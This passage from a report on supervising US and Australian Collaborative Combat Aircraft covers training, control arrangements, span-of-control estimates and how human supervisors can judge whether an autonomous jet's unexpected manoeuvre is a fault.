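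CCAs need not take off from the same bases as crewed fighters, so the people who launched a CCA and the pilot who commanded it may be hundreds of miles apart when it lands. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, pointed out that crewed aircraft already meet in the air after leaving different bases. But Jensen expects many people to handle a CCA during a day. A pilot who takes over halfway through a mission may be held up by an order somebody else gave, and each would know only part of what happened.

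Epperson also wants crews to examine their own decisions in the debrief as closely as the software's. He warned them not to assume that a CCA is just another fighter in a normal formation. If they do, they may rate the software poorly for not flying as a human would, and miss tactics that suit it better.

### When the aircraft changes overnight

A good debrief should lead to a correction. A human wingman who makes a mistake can resolve to do better, and the flight lead knows roughly what will be different next time. With a CCA, the correction would be new software, which Jensen hopes to have by the next morning. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, described testers already doing something similar with an F-16 flown by artificial intelligence. They collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day, according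 to Military Times.

The Air Force has organised the programme around frequent change. Helfrich called the first aircraft's software only a starting point, and the contracts reward companies for acting on operators' comments. The service also buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. By February 2026 it had flown Collins's software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. A crew member could eventually supervise either aircraft running software from any of several companies, and Jensen said these products are not equally good at everything.

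Common standards solve part of the problem. All the software works with the same control display, so an F-22 pilot should be able to use an updated CCA straight away. But an update can change how the aircraft behaves without changing the display. A pilot may touch the same patrol symbol as the day before and get a wider turn or an earlier retreat. The familiar display could make the change harder to notice, since it gives no sign that the pilot has something to learn.

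Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, who moderated the February panel, asked how the Air Force would train people to keep up. Epperson replied, "We're not there yet." He expects the software to change considerably before the aircraft enters service, and he expects the experimental unit to learn from this process which changes matter to the pilot.

Pilots would need a lesson for an update that changes when the jet breaks off an attack, but probably not for one that makes it hold its altitude more steadily. Someone has to decide which updates need a lesson, and the software company may not know which changes would surprise a pilot in combat. The operators who work with the engineers every day are well placed to judge this now. Once there are hundreds of aircraft, each squadron may need someone to do that job.

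Frequent updates also weaken the kind of trust Helfrich described, because after a major change some of the pilots' experience is with a version that no longer exists. Patriot crews had a related problem in 2003, when their training had not prepared them for the war they were fighting, but their equipment stayed the same from night to night.

### Simulation first or live flying first

Kendall would address the problem of trust by starting with simulators. Pilots fight a battle together in cockpits whose sensors show simulated threats and friendly aircraft. They can do this far more often than they can fly, so they gain experience faster. In the simulations Kendall described, the side with CCAs won easily and lost no crewed fighters. These results may persuade pilots that CCAs are worth having, but they do not show how much training pilots need to use them well.

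Kendall also fears that the Air Force could treat early setbacks in live exercises as an excuse to retreat. A mistake in a simulator does no harm, and the crew can try again within minutes. Cropsey argued similarly in December that crews should make their mistakes in virtual space before anyone's life is at stake.

Another advantage of simulators is that they can run the same mission autonomy software that flies the real jet, whereas they can only imitate a human wingman. Helfrich said that the Collins and Shield AI software had behaved in flight as it had in the virtual environment. However, the team was still learning how to allow for wind and wind shear. Simulators only model the weather, sensors and radio links, so the software could respond to the real ones in ways that nobody has seen.

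Jbeily accepts that simulators have a place but insists on some live flight. He compares this to missile training, in which Navy pilots fire a real missile at a drone on a range so that they will be comfortable doing it in combat, when he expects people to fall back on their training. He thinks pilots also need to experience a real aircraft joining their formation or firing a weapon at their command.

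He also conceded that a CCA may be dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilot who directs it, which weakens his argument. At that distance the pilot sees only symbols on a screen, which look the same whether the aircraft is real or simulated, so live flying does less to help the pilot get used to the jet. Live flying is more useful when the aircraft fly close together, where a wrong turn could kill someone, and for checking whether the simulator is accurate.

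The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Kendall also wants experience in the field and Jbeily wants a mixture. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of crews trained mainly in simulators with crews trained mainly in live flights. Until someone does, crews should probably do most of their repetitions in simulators and use live flights to find out where the simulators are wrong. They would need both to know when to distrust the aircraft, because a simulator is the safest place to rehearse failures that engineers have thought of, while a live exercise is more likely to produce ones they have not.

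Supervisors may find it hard to keep up live practice once the squadrons are running. Jensen listed as an advantage of autonomous aircraft that they need no training to stay proficient. An air force could save money by leaving its CCAs on the ground in peacetime, but their supervisors would then seldom work with a real one. The Army's Shadow crews similarly fell out of practice at home.

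## Who directs several aircraft at once: fighter pilot, air battle manager or ground crew

The F-22 pilot who commanded a YFQ-44A in October 2026 had only one CCA to supervise. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter, according to Trevithick, and the US Air Force has not made clear how many it now expects one person to manage. A pilot with eight would have to direct them all while flying the fighter, so some of the supervision may go to people in a radar aircraft, a ground station or a command centre.

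### What people know in each seat

The people in these places start with different knowledge, see different parts of a battle and have different amounts of time.

| | Fighter cockpit | Radar aircraft or ground station | Command centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The fighter's own sensors and whatever other aircraft share | A wide air picture from many radars | The whole campaign, including targets, available forces and the commander's priorities |
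| Time to decide | Often seconds, while flying | Seconds to minutes | About a day for the next plan, minutes for a diversion |
| Knowledge the person already has | Flying, aviation and air combat | Tactics and directing many aircraft at once | Planning, priorities and matching weapons to targets |
| What is missing | A wide view and spare attention | Experience of looking after an aircraft with no pilot in it | The details of a fast-changing fight |

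A supervisor in any of these three jobs would also have to learn how the agent behaves, because none of them has taught that until now.

An air battle manager seems the natural supervisor for several CCAs because the job already consists of directing aircraft from a distance. Air University likens one such officer to an "offensive coordinator", the coach who plans an American football team's attacks, and says the work also involves ground and sea units. Battle managers also get good information. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Air Force took a portable system to an exercise in the Pacific in the summer of 2025. The system can combine hundreds of data streams from radars and other sensors into one air picture.

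But the fighters that battle managers direct have pilots in them. When a battle manager sends a fighter to intercept something, the pilot checks the fuel, avoids bad weather and objects if the order makes no sense. The battle manager can leave all this to the pilot. With a CCA, the battle manager has to know which of these things the software handles, and whether it would reject a bad order or carry it out. Battle managers may therefore need more aeronautical knowledge to direct a CCA than a crewed fighter, despite the extra automation.

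Almost anybody could sit in a ground station. Coffman's *178th Wing hosts CCA C2E demonstration, accelerates next-generation capabilities* describes a trial in Ohio from 5 to 7 August 2026, at which five companies showed portable stations for commanding CCAs. Air Force officials asked potential operators for their opinions of the equipment. The service plans to award a contract in the summer of 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*. The choice of operators for such trials matters because a display that suits Reaper pilots could leave out information that a battle manager or a newcomer would need.

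### Quick reactions or concentrated force

CSIS describes a trade-off between directing aircraft from a cockpit and from a command centre. Control from the cockpit allows quick reactions to a changing fight, while control from a command centre makes it easier to concentrate aircraft where they matter most to the campaign. The study uses an imaginary war to examine which missions need more of each kind of control.

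Directing CCAs from the cockpit suits a sweep for enemy fighters. In one example, two F-35s with four CCAs each are about to meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back and consult the crew of a radar aircraft or the command centre. The leader can do this quickly only if planners have already prepared a set of missions to choose from. Such a set is much like the playbook that Jensen's unit is writing.

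Attacks on supply lines suit the command centre, because planners have to choose targets across a wide area. They might send CCAs to protect a salvo of cruise missiles fired by a ship and an Army battery, and no single pilot would know enough to arrange that. The search for mobile targets is an exception, directed from the cockpit because nobody knows in advance where the targets will be. For defence against aircraft and missiles over a large area, CSIS prefers a radar aircraft or a ground command centre, where one commander can combine CCAs with ships and missile batteries.

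The study also suggests that in close air support, meaning attacks near friendly troops, the ground controllers who now guide pilots to targets could direct CCAs themselves. This would make the controller's position "a kind of cockpit". These controllers know the ground battle better than anyone in the air, but they would be new to looking after the aircraft itself.

People in different roles will sometimes want the same aircraft. CSIS describes a scenario in which F-35s and CCAs are on a sweep when the command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. The commander could send the CCAs to defend it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. Staff at the command post know more about the larger danger, but the flight leader can better judge how the sweep would go without the CCAs. Staff who make such decisions need enough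 tactical knowledge to estimate the added risk to the flight that loses them.

These scenarios are thought experiments, and CSIS wants war games and exercises to test them. They assume that both sides can still support their forces from space and through computer networks. Heavy jamming would make distant command harder.

### Penney's case for a single leader

Heather Penney, a Mitchell Institute researcher and former F-16 pilot, wants the fighter pilot to control any CCA in the pilot's formation. According to Defense News, Penney opposes sharing control with a second operator because the two people might send the aircraft conflicting orders.

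Penney (2022) argues in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* that a CCA's effectiveness will depend more on how well it works with people than on its weapons and sensors. Engineers should therefore work with experienced combat crews from the start to model its behaviour on human formations. A fighter pilot, who already knows those formations, would then have less to learn.

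Penney also suggests that some CCAs could fly "untethered", meaning they do not belong to a particular crewed aircraft. An air battle manager in a nearby radar aircraft, such as an E-7, rather than a pilot, could direct a network of these on electronic warfare missions.

The argument for a single leader is good, but it does not show that the leader must be a pilot, because a battle manager could also be the only person giving orders. The pilot's main advantages are a short radio link and a close view of the same fight, and both advantages shrink when the CCA is a hundred miles away.

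Penney's rule would also prevent the diversion that CSIS describes, unless the pilot could formally hand the CCAs over to the command centre. The pilot and the command centre would then both have to know who was in charge at each moment and which earlier orders the aircraft were still following. People can lose track of this under pressure, as Hawley thinks the Patriot tactical director did with the batteries' firing mode in 2003.

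### Australia's Ghost Bats and the E-7A

Australia has tested controlling its Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat from a radar aircraft. In a trial announced in June 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail in flight took control of two Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). Boeing (2025) says the trial also included a third, simulated Ghost Bat and practice in flying the drones ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them.

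A missile test on 8 December 2025 divided the work among more people. An E-7A, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and a Ghost Bat took off from separate places and linked their data. The Super Hornet crew detected a target drone, tracked it and shared the information. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its position, received authorisation through the E-7A and fired a missile that destroyed the drone, according to OKDIARIO's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough*. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025) that the E-7A had custody of the Ghost Bat and gave it the authority to engage.

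The fighter crew found the target, but the E-7A crew commanded the uncrewed aircraft. One advantage of this arrangement is that the E-7A carries its own large radar, so its crew may be able to check a fighter's report before authorising a shot. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no second source. The advantage disappears if the E-7A crew simply accept the track they receive, and a test on a range against a known target drone could not show whether they would.

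Chappell did not give the backgrounds of the people aboard the E-7A who controlled the Ghost Bats. They may have been members of the aircraft's usual mission crew, whose work includes directing other aircraft, or specialists brought aboard for the trials. If they were ordinary battle managers, the trials would be useful evidence that a supervisor does not need to be a pilot, at least with two aircraft and no real enemy.

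The Ghost Bat's ground station has one operator for launch and recovery and another for carrying out the mission, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). The air force's first Ghost Bat operator, Wing Commander Philip Parsons, had served for 40 years and flown the F-111 strike aircraft and the Super Hornet. Australia began with a very experienced aviator working alongside the designers, much as the United States did.

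The Australian government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. At three each, 12 fighters on a mission would bring 36 Ghost Bats. If each operator directed two, as in the June 2025 trial, the mission would need 18 operators, probably more than an air force would want to put in the air for that job. One person may be able to manage many more than two, but the trial did not establish the limit. The Ghost Bat flew with F-35s and other crewed jets in a large Pacific exercise in June 2026, but Military Times' *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (2026) does not report who directed it or how many each person handled.

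### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Human factors researchers have tried to calculate this limit, the span of control, which they usually call "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended an earlier formula from research on ground robots:

aircraft = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can operate by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor takes to correct a problem, including understanding it, choosing a solution and sending the order. Waiting time is how long an aircraft that needs help goes without it because the supervisor is busy with another aircraft or has not noticed. The 1 at the end stands for the aircraft the supervisor is attending to while the others fly on.

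If each aircraft can fly alone for 300 seconds, then needs 30 seconds of attention and never has to wait for it, one supervisor can direct 300 / 30 + 1, or 11 aircraft. The supervisor would attend to each in turn and finish with the last just as the first needed help again. If each aircraft also waits for 70 seconds, the number falls to 300 / (30 + 70) + 1, or four.

Even without any waiting, 11 aircraft would be too many in practice, because the supervisor would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would reduce the number to seven.

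Under the formula, better software that doubled the neglect time to 600 seconds would raise the limit from four aircraft to seven. Training the supervisor to notice and reach problems sooner would also raise it to seven if the training cut the wait from 70 seconds to 20.

Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving a simulated robot a goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long. People using the robots stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robot to sort out small problems. A supervisor with good agent knowledge might leave the same machine alone for longer, and could then supervise more machines.

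To test the effect of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine had some flying experience, averaging 120 hours. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13. The researchers compared four levels of computer assistance, ranging from a table of times and targets to a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

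In the busier session, the time drones spent waiting for their supervisor reduced the estimated span of control by 36 per cent with the highest level of assistance and by up to 67 per cent with less. Most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone and 82 seconds while the supervisor worked on a solution. Forgotten drones kept circling after they should have attacked, and others flew into threatened areas while their supervisor did nothing.

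The second-highest level of help, which warned people of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, seems to have backfired. In the harder session, people spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones and then faced several problems at once.

Only three people used each level of assistance, so the percentages could easily change in a larger trial. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many aircraft a particular person could control. It assumes that the aircraft are identical and work independently. CCAs may cooperate, in which case ordering a group of four might take no longer than ordering one. But a person will have to approve each CCA's use of weapons, and if several reach their targets together, some may have to wait for approval. Better flying software would do little to shorten that wait.

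One person can supervise many more machines if they do not have to keep up with each one. Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had supervised 100 robots of various kinds in field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But *GURU* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in engineering and military operations, reports that the person's workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. DARPA also demonstrated one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. But the commander could not have corrected the aircraft without communications, so those trials provide little evidence of how many a person can control.

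### Training, a better display or a second person

Cropsey warned in December 2026 about "drowning people in the data". He said the mental load was already overwhelming operators' ability to do everything the Air Force needs from them. CCAs will add data from many more sensors, and the person receiving it has to decide where to point and what to shoot.

Jensen told the Air & Space Forces Association panel in February that he expects the burden to fall as the software improves. That is reasonable, because better software lengthens neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can operate acceptably without a person's attention.

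Designers are still working on the simple controls that Cropsey wants. An executive at General Atomics conceded that using a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The company's February 2026 test replaced the tablet from an earlier flight with software running on the F-22 itself, although Jensen was still describing control by tablet later that month. Penney said companies were leaning towards voice commands, which would take less of the pilot's attention but might be hard to use with several aircraft. BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet to help pilots manage more data.

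Easier controls, such as a tablet as simple as a telephone, may save less time than expected. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into checking which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Easier controls would speed up the last step, which in their experience was a minor part of the total.

A display can also help a supervisor notice and understand a problem. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many existing displays scatter the information among camera feeds, maps and panels of figures, so the supervisor has to piece it together. Software could do some of that work. The U.S. Air Force reported in September 2025 that experiments with AI had improved the speed and accuracy of battle management. But some people in the 2008 experiment became absorbed in the computer's advice, which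 is a reason to test such aids on busy missions before relying on them.

Training can shorten the time a pilot spends thinking, because one who knows the agent well should recognise trouble sooner and spend less time watching aircraft that are doing fine. In Defense Daily's *Collaborative Aircraft Require Step Up In Battle Management, Air Force Official Says*, an Air Force official said that more complex future battles would demand more training. *ACC Boss* (Tirpak, 2023) reports that Gen. Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's fighter command, wanted pilots to learn to work with one CCA before controlling two or more. Adding aircraft one at a time would also let instructors see at what number each pilot starts to lose track. But even an expert can think through only one difficult problem at a time, which limits how much training can help.

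Aircraft designers have used a second crew member before. According to Penney's report, the engineers of the F-4, a fighter of the 1960s, feared that its pilot could not fly, manage the radar and fire missiles all at once, so they added a second cockpit for someone to run the sensors and weapons. The Air Force wanted a single pilot for the F-15, which replaced the F-4, and better displays and computers let one person do both jobs.

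The same solution is harder to apply to CCAs because the F-22, which will be the first fighter to control them, has only one seat. A second person would have to sit in a radar aircraft or on the ground, would depend on a data link, and might also be helping several other pilots. If that person could also command the CCAs, the formation would have the divided leadership that Penney wants to avoid.

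The second person could instead watch the CCAs' fuel, position and condition and warn the pilot, who alone would give the orders. Most of the waiting in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell came from problems that nobody had noticed, so a second observer might help a good deal even without any authority. The job would require aeronautical and agent knowledge more than a fighter pilot's tactical judgement, so it is a promising role for people who have never flown.

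The Air Force could find out which remedy it needs by recording how long each CCA waits for help during exercises, and why. If pilots often fail to notice a problem, they need better alerts or a second person. If they notice but take too long to decide, they need more training, and if problems arrive too fast, they need fewer aircraft to direct.

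## Teaching supervisors to judge unexpected behaviour

A pilot directing several CCAs can check each one only occasionally, and will sometimes find one doing something odd. The pilot then has to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether to stop it. In a September 2026 essay, the CCA test pilot Search argued that the Air Force's manuals do not teach people how to make that decision.

### An inappropriate turn

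In autumn 2025 Search stood by during test flights to take over if the aircraft's agent went wrong. He recalls that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler. The aircraft made the inappropriate turn that he corrected with a pre-planned heading on its first live flight with the mission autonomy core. A person could have stayed inside the mapped area by using common sense, and an ordinary autopilot by following its rules. The software was probably Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, which General Atomics used for what it called the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission, according to Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A*.

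Test pilots learn to stop when a machine does something unexpected. This makes sense with older software, because if programmers have specified everything an autopilot should do, any other behaviour is a malfunction. Aircraft manuals follow the same logic, with checklists for normal flight and emergencies, and a fixed set of approved actions for a lost radio link.

An agent's unexpected action may be a sound solution, but Search fears that people under stress in combat will cancel whatever they do not understand. He argues that an air force that won't give its agents any latitude should buy more remotely piloted drones or missiles instead.

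The only surprise the essay describes was a bad one, so it is hard to tell how often a surprising move in flight turns out to be right. Good surprises may become more common as agents take on harder tasks than staying inside a box.

Some surprises will also come from the flight autonomy, where the old rule still holds. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, and Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. When a jet cannot hold its height, the supervisor should not wait to see whether the behaviour is intentional, but a smooth turn in an unexpected direction is much harder to judge.

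### A manual for agents on any airframe

Search proposes a manual that would cover every airframe, because a lesson about software that runs on several types of aircraft doesn't belong in the manual for one jet. The Air Force already has manuals that cover one kind of mission across many aircraft, such as flight testing or evacuating patients by air. Search rejects three alternatives: orders from senior leaders, a vague instruction to "expect the unexpected", and an amendment to the Pentagon's weapons directive, which is too general for this much detail.

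The manual would rate each task by how difficult it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how difficult it is for a person. A pilot who has supported ground troops in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle to switch to the B-2 stealth bomber's mission. But an agent that trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to bombing more easily than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Search would therefore rate tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, rather than whole types of mission.

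His example is a routine patrol whose area loses one corner. A human pilot would easily adjust the route. For an agent, the number of possible routes grows enormously, and it may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the boundary. Search does not specify whether the short cut would stay inside the new area. A short cut inside the area might make a better patrol than the one the supervisor had in mind, but if it crossed the closed corner, the jet might meet another aircraft or friendly artillery fire. The supervisor can't tell whether the route is safe from how strange it looks, and has to know why the corner closed and whether the agent received the new boundary.

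According to Search, unexpected behaviour would currently lead to a change in Air Force-wide rules, an amendment to one aircraft's manual, or no fix. With a shared manual, crews could describe the problem in common terms and pass the answer to every fleet that uses the software.

He also wants measured probabilities to replace gut feeling where possible. Simulators could produce a "heatmap" of how reliable the agent is at each task under different conditions. Supervisors would still have to ask whether the sensor data in training was of the same quality as the data on the mission, and whether the latest update had introduced a bug.

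The last factor in the rating is how much attention the supervisor can give. Search says one person can fly one drone when landing it by joystick, and potentially hundreds when they are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. The manual would rate a task as harder for the agent if the agent was likely to need commands more often than the supervisor could give them.

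### The odds that a surprising turn is a fault

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what such measurements could do for a supervisor. Here a fault means any unsound decision, whether it comes from a bug or from unfamiliar conditions:

chance of a fault after a surprise = (faults × surprise rate for faults) / (faults × surprise rate for faults + sound decisions × surprise rate for sound decisions)

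The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's decisions are faults, and that surprising turns follow 60 per cent of faults and 5 per cent of sound decisions. Suppose also that faults rise to 10 per cent outside the agent's training conditions, while the other two figures stay the same.

| Out of 1,000 decisions (invented numbers) | Conditions like those in training | Outside those conditions |
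|---|---|---|
| Faults | 20 | 100 |
| Surprising turns after a fault | 12 | 60 |
| Surprising turns after a sound decision | 49 | 45 |
| All surprising turns | 61 | 105 |
| Chance that a surprising turn is a fault | About 20% | About 57% |

When an autonomous aircraft makes a surprising turn in conditions covered by its training, the turn is probably sound. A fault is far more likely than a sound decision to produce such a turn, but sound decisions are so much more common that they still account for most surprising turns. Patriot crews in 2003 faced a similar problem, because friendly aircraft were far more common than the missiles that the computer reported. Outside the training conditions, a surprising turn is more likely than not to come from a fault, so the supervisor needs to know which conditions apply before judging it.

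Agent knowledge also changes the odds that a surprising turn is a fault, because someone who knows the agent well will recognise more of its sound decisions. If only 1 per cent of those decisions came as a surprise, the supervisor would see about 22 surprising turns in familiar conditions instead of 61, and a little over half would be faults. An expert would be surprised less often than a beginner and would have more reason to act when surprised.

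### When to step in

A supervisor who knows there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault must still compare the harm from the two possible mistakes, which is rarely equal. Let L be the harm from leaving a fault alone and K the harm from overriding a sound decision. If the supervisor can only step in or do nothing, and stepping in fixes the fault, the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of a fault is greater than K / (K + L).

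On a test flight with other aircraft nearby, an unnecessary override wastes a few minutes, but an uncorrected fault could cause a collision. If a collision is 99 times as bad as the lost time, the threshold for overriding is a 1 per cent chance of a fault. By that reasoning Search was right to act, and would have been even if the turn had proved sound.

On a quiet patrol, letting a fault run might do only twice as much harm as a needless correction. The supervisor should then stop the turn if the chance of a fault is above 33 per cent, which means leaving it alone in familiar conditions and stopping it in unfamiliar ones. In combat, the turn might be drawing an enemy away from a crewed fighter. If stopping it needlessly would do nine times as much harm as letting a fault run, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the supervisor should let the jet continue in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

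Supervisors can often wait a few seconds and look again. Suppose that the jet keeps heading for the boundary after 80 per cent of the surprising turns that are faults, but after only 20 per cent of those that are sound. Seeing it do so would raise the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about half. However, a jet at 500 knots covers about 1,300 metres in five seconds, so a supervisor can wait that long with two miles to spare but not with another aircraft close by.

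L also depends on how soon the pilot can check the jet again. If that will not be for five minutes, leaving the jet alone means accepting five minutes of whatever it is doing. This makes L larger and lowers the threshold, so a busy pilot should sometimes stop a turn that a pilot with time to watch would allow.

### Reading about an agent or practising with it

Search's manual would give supervisors written information about agents. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading is a good way to learn about a software teammate. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, 60 people played a surveillance game in which they steered one aircraft with mouse clicks while software flew another. The pair had to decide whether targets were hostile, then fly within range of the hostile ones to identify their weapons. The software's aircraft could take more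 damage, so it was the better one to send into danger.

One group first read a six-page document about the software's decisions, strengths and weaknesses. A second group played a practice round with the software. The third learned only how to give the software commands. Everyone played four four-minute rounds, then took a three-question quiz on what the software would do.

| Average result | Read the document | Practised with the software | Commands only |
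|---|---|---|---|
| Score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz score out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the preparation changed how people played. Both prepared groups were more likely to send the tougher aircraft after weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The third group began to discover the same tactic later. Preparation therefore seems to have helped people find the tactic sooner, which matters more in combat than in a game they can play four times.

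People who prepared by reading overrode the software most often and were wary of its fully automatic mode. Many gave it all the dangerous work, which was safe but ruled out the highest scores, because the software could not identify every weapon by itself in time. Eight said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the software run by itself, but they reported more effort and frustration, and a weaker grasp of how it worked inside. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experiment.

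Seven of the 60 people sent the software so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft. Some were overwhelmed or failed the round. A pilot who responded to every surprise by taking over the steering could have the same problems.

Even the prepared groups scored low on the quiz. At least one question offered only two answers, and if every question did, guessing would have produced an average score of 1.5. One question concerned a rule under which the software moved to a quarter of the map only if that quarter held at least seven more unknown targets than any other. Only 45 per cent of the readers correctly answered what would happen with a lead of six.

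The game did not test the judgement that Search is concerned with. The software followed fixed rules, so it was not an agent in the sense used for CCAs, and the researchers did not plant faults for players to distinguish from unexpected but sound behaviour. The players were university students and staff, not aircrew, and most had years of gaming experience.

### What agent knowledge consists of

In interviews, the players said it had helped them most to know how the software chose its route and targets, and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the exact formulas too complex to use during play. People with experience of artificial intelligence did no better on the quiz than others in the prepared groups, and may have done worse, perhaps because they assumed that this software worked like other software they knew. This weak evidence suggests that a supervisor can understand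 an agent well without being able to program one.

For a CCA, the supervisor would first need to know what the agent's training rewarded. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the usual method, in which software earns points and penalties for the results of its actions. If an agent earned points for covering ground, for example, a supervisor who knew this would understand why it cut a corner. The supervisor would also need to know the range of conditions the agent trained in, including the shapes of the areas, the quality of the sensors and the behaviour of the opponents.

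Supervisors also need to know what information reaches the agent. It may be turning away from a threat that is not on the supervisor's screen, or it may never have received an order that closed part of the airspace. Supervisors need to know the agent's known failures and their early signs, what changed in the latest update, and a fallback command for each phase of the flight. They should also know what the jet will do after obeying that command, because a heading that is safe for one minute may lead into a mountain after five.

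Supervisors who know these things may still instinctively distrust surprises. In *Explanations and trust* (2023), 148 people watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and then left it. Their trust fell after the change, although leaving the path was not necessarily an error. It fell least when the robot explained why it had changed course and what it had noticed around it. This supports Search's worry that people reject what they don't expect, although watching a video is very different from commanding an armed jet.

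If instructors use the simulator only to rehearse failures, training could make pilots more likely to assume that unexpected behaviour is a fault. The exercises also need many cases in which the aircraft does something unexpected but correct, and pilots should learn afterwards which actions were correct and which were faults.

### Can anyone measure the odds for combat?

Engineers can measure an agent's behaviour in a simulator very precisely. A million runs, as many as the testers of Kendall's F-16 did overnight, would give an almost exact estimate of a 2 per cent fault rate, but the estimate would hold only for the simulator.

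Supervisors see too few live flights to quickly correct a wrong estimate of the fault rate. If the true rate were 2 per cent, 100 live tasks would produce two faults on average, and about one time in eight they would produce none. By the time a unit had flown enough to be sure of the rate, the company would probably have changed the software.

Conditions in combat are also much messier. Search explains in the technical paper that the experimental F-16 received its opponent's position and movements directly, in fewer than 100 numbers. A combat aircraft has to work these out from sensors that may deliver megabits of data every second. Radar warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose targets, and without satellite navigation an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After an hour of jamming, an agent's instruments could show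 it inside its boundary when it is well outside.

Researchers built a simple training program called Tunnel to help with this. An agent flies a simulated F-16 down a narrow passage, and researchers can change its sensors, task or threats in days, whereas adapting an existing combat simulator may take months. Such tests could quickly show which changes cause an agent to make errors, but the passage is too simple to show how often it would fail in battle.

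An enemy would also try to change the fault rate. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) quotes a Chinese electronic warfare strategy, "hide the real and inject the false". If CCAs turned away from a certain radar signal, an enemy who discovered this could transmit it whenever that was useful. The measured fault rate would then be wrong when supervisors most needed it. Kendall expects that CCAs may soon fight other CCAs, and said in Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) that intelligence about each side's systems and weaknesses will play a significant role.

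Hayhurst and colleagues propose a coarser tool, which would rate the data behind a CCA on seven criteria, such as its security and how well the aircraft can interpret its surroundings. Commanders would see levels of risk rather than exact probabilities, which may be enough for many decisions. If the threshold is 1 per cent or 90 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of a fault leads to the same decision as a 57 per cent chance. Precise figures matter only when the two mistakes are about equally harmful, and then a wrong choice does less damage on average.

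### Can anyone use the odds in seconds?

People are bad at this kind of reasoning. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that about 4 per cent of people solve such problems when the figures are given as probabilities, about 24 per cent when they are given as counts, such as 12 faults in 61 surprising turns, and 47 per cent when a diagram is added to the counts. A manual should therefore print counts and diagrams. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students who had an hour's training and then received probabilities did no better than untrained students who received counts.

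Training helps, but how long the benefit lasts depends on the method. In one study that Fenwick and colleagues review, people who learned to put numbers into the formula were right about 60 per cent of the time afterwards, but only about 20 per cent five weeks later. People who learned to draw the problem as counts started at 75 to 90 per cent and stayed high. When rewards were offered, people taught the formula stayed at about 70 per cent, partly because some of them practised. Like navigation for airline pilots, this mental skill seems to fade quickly without use.

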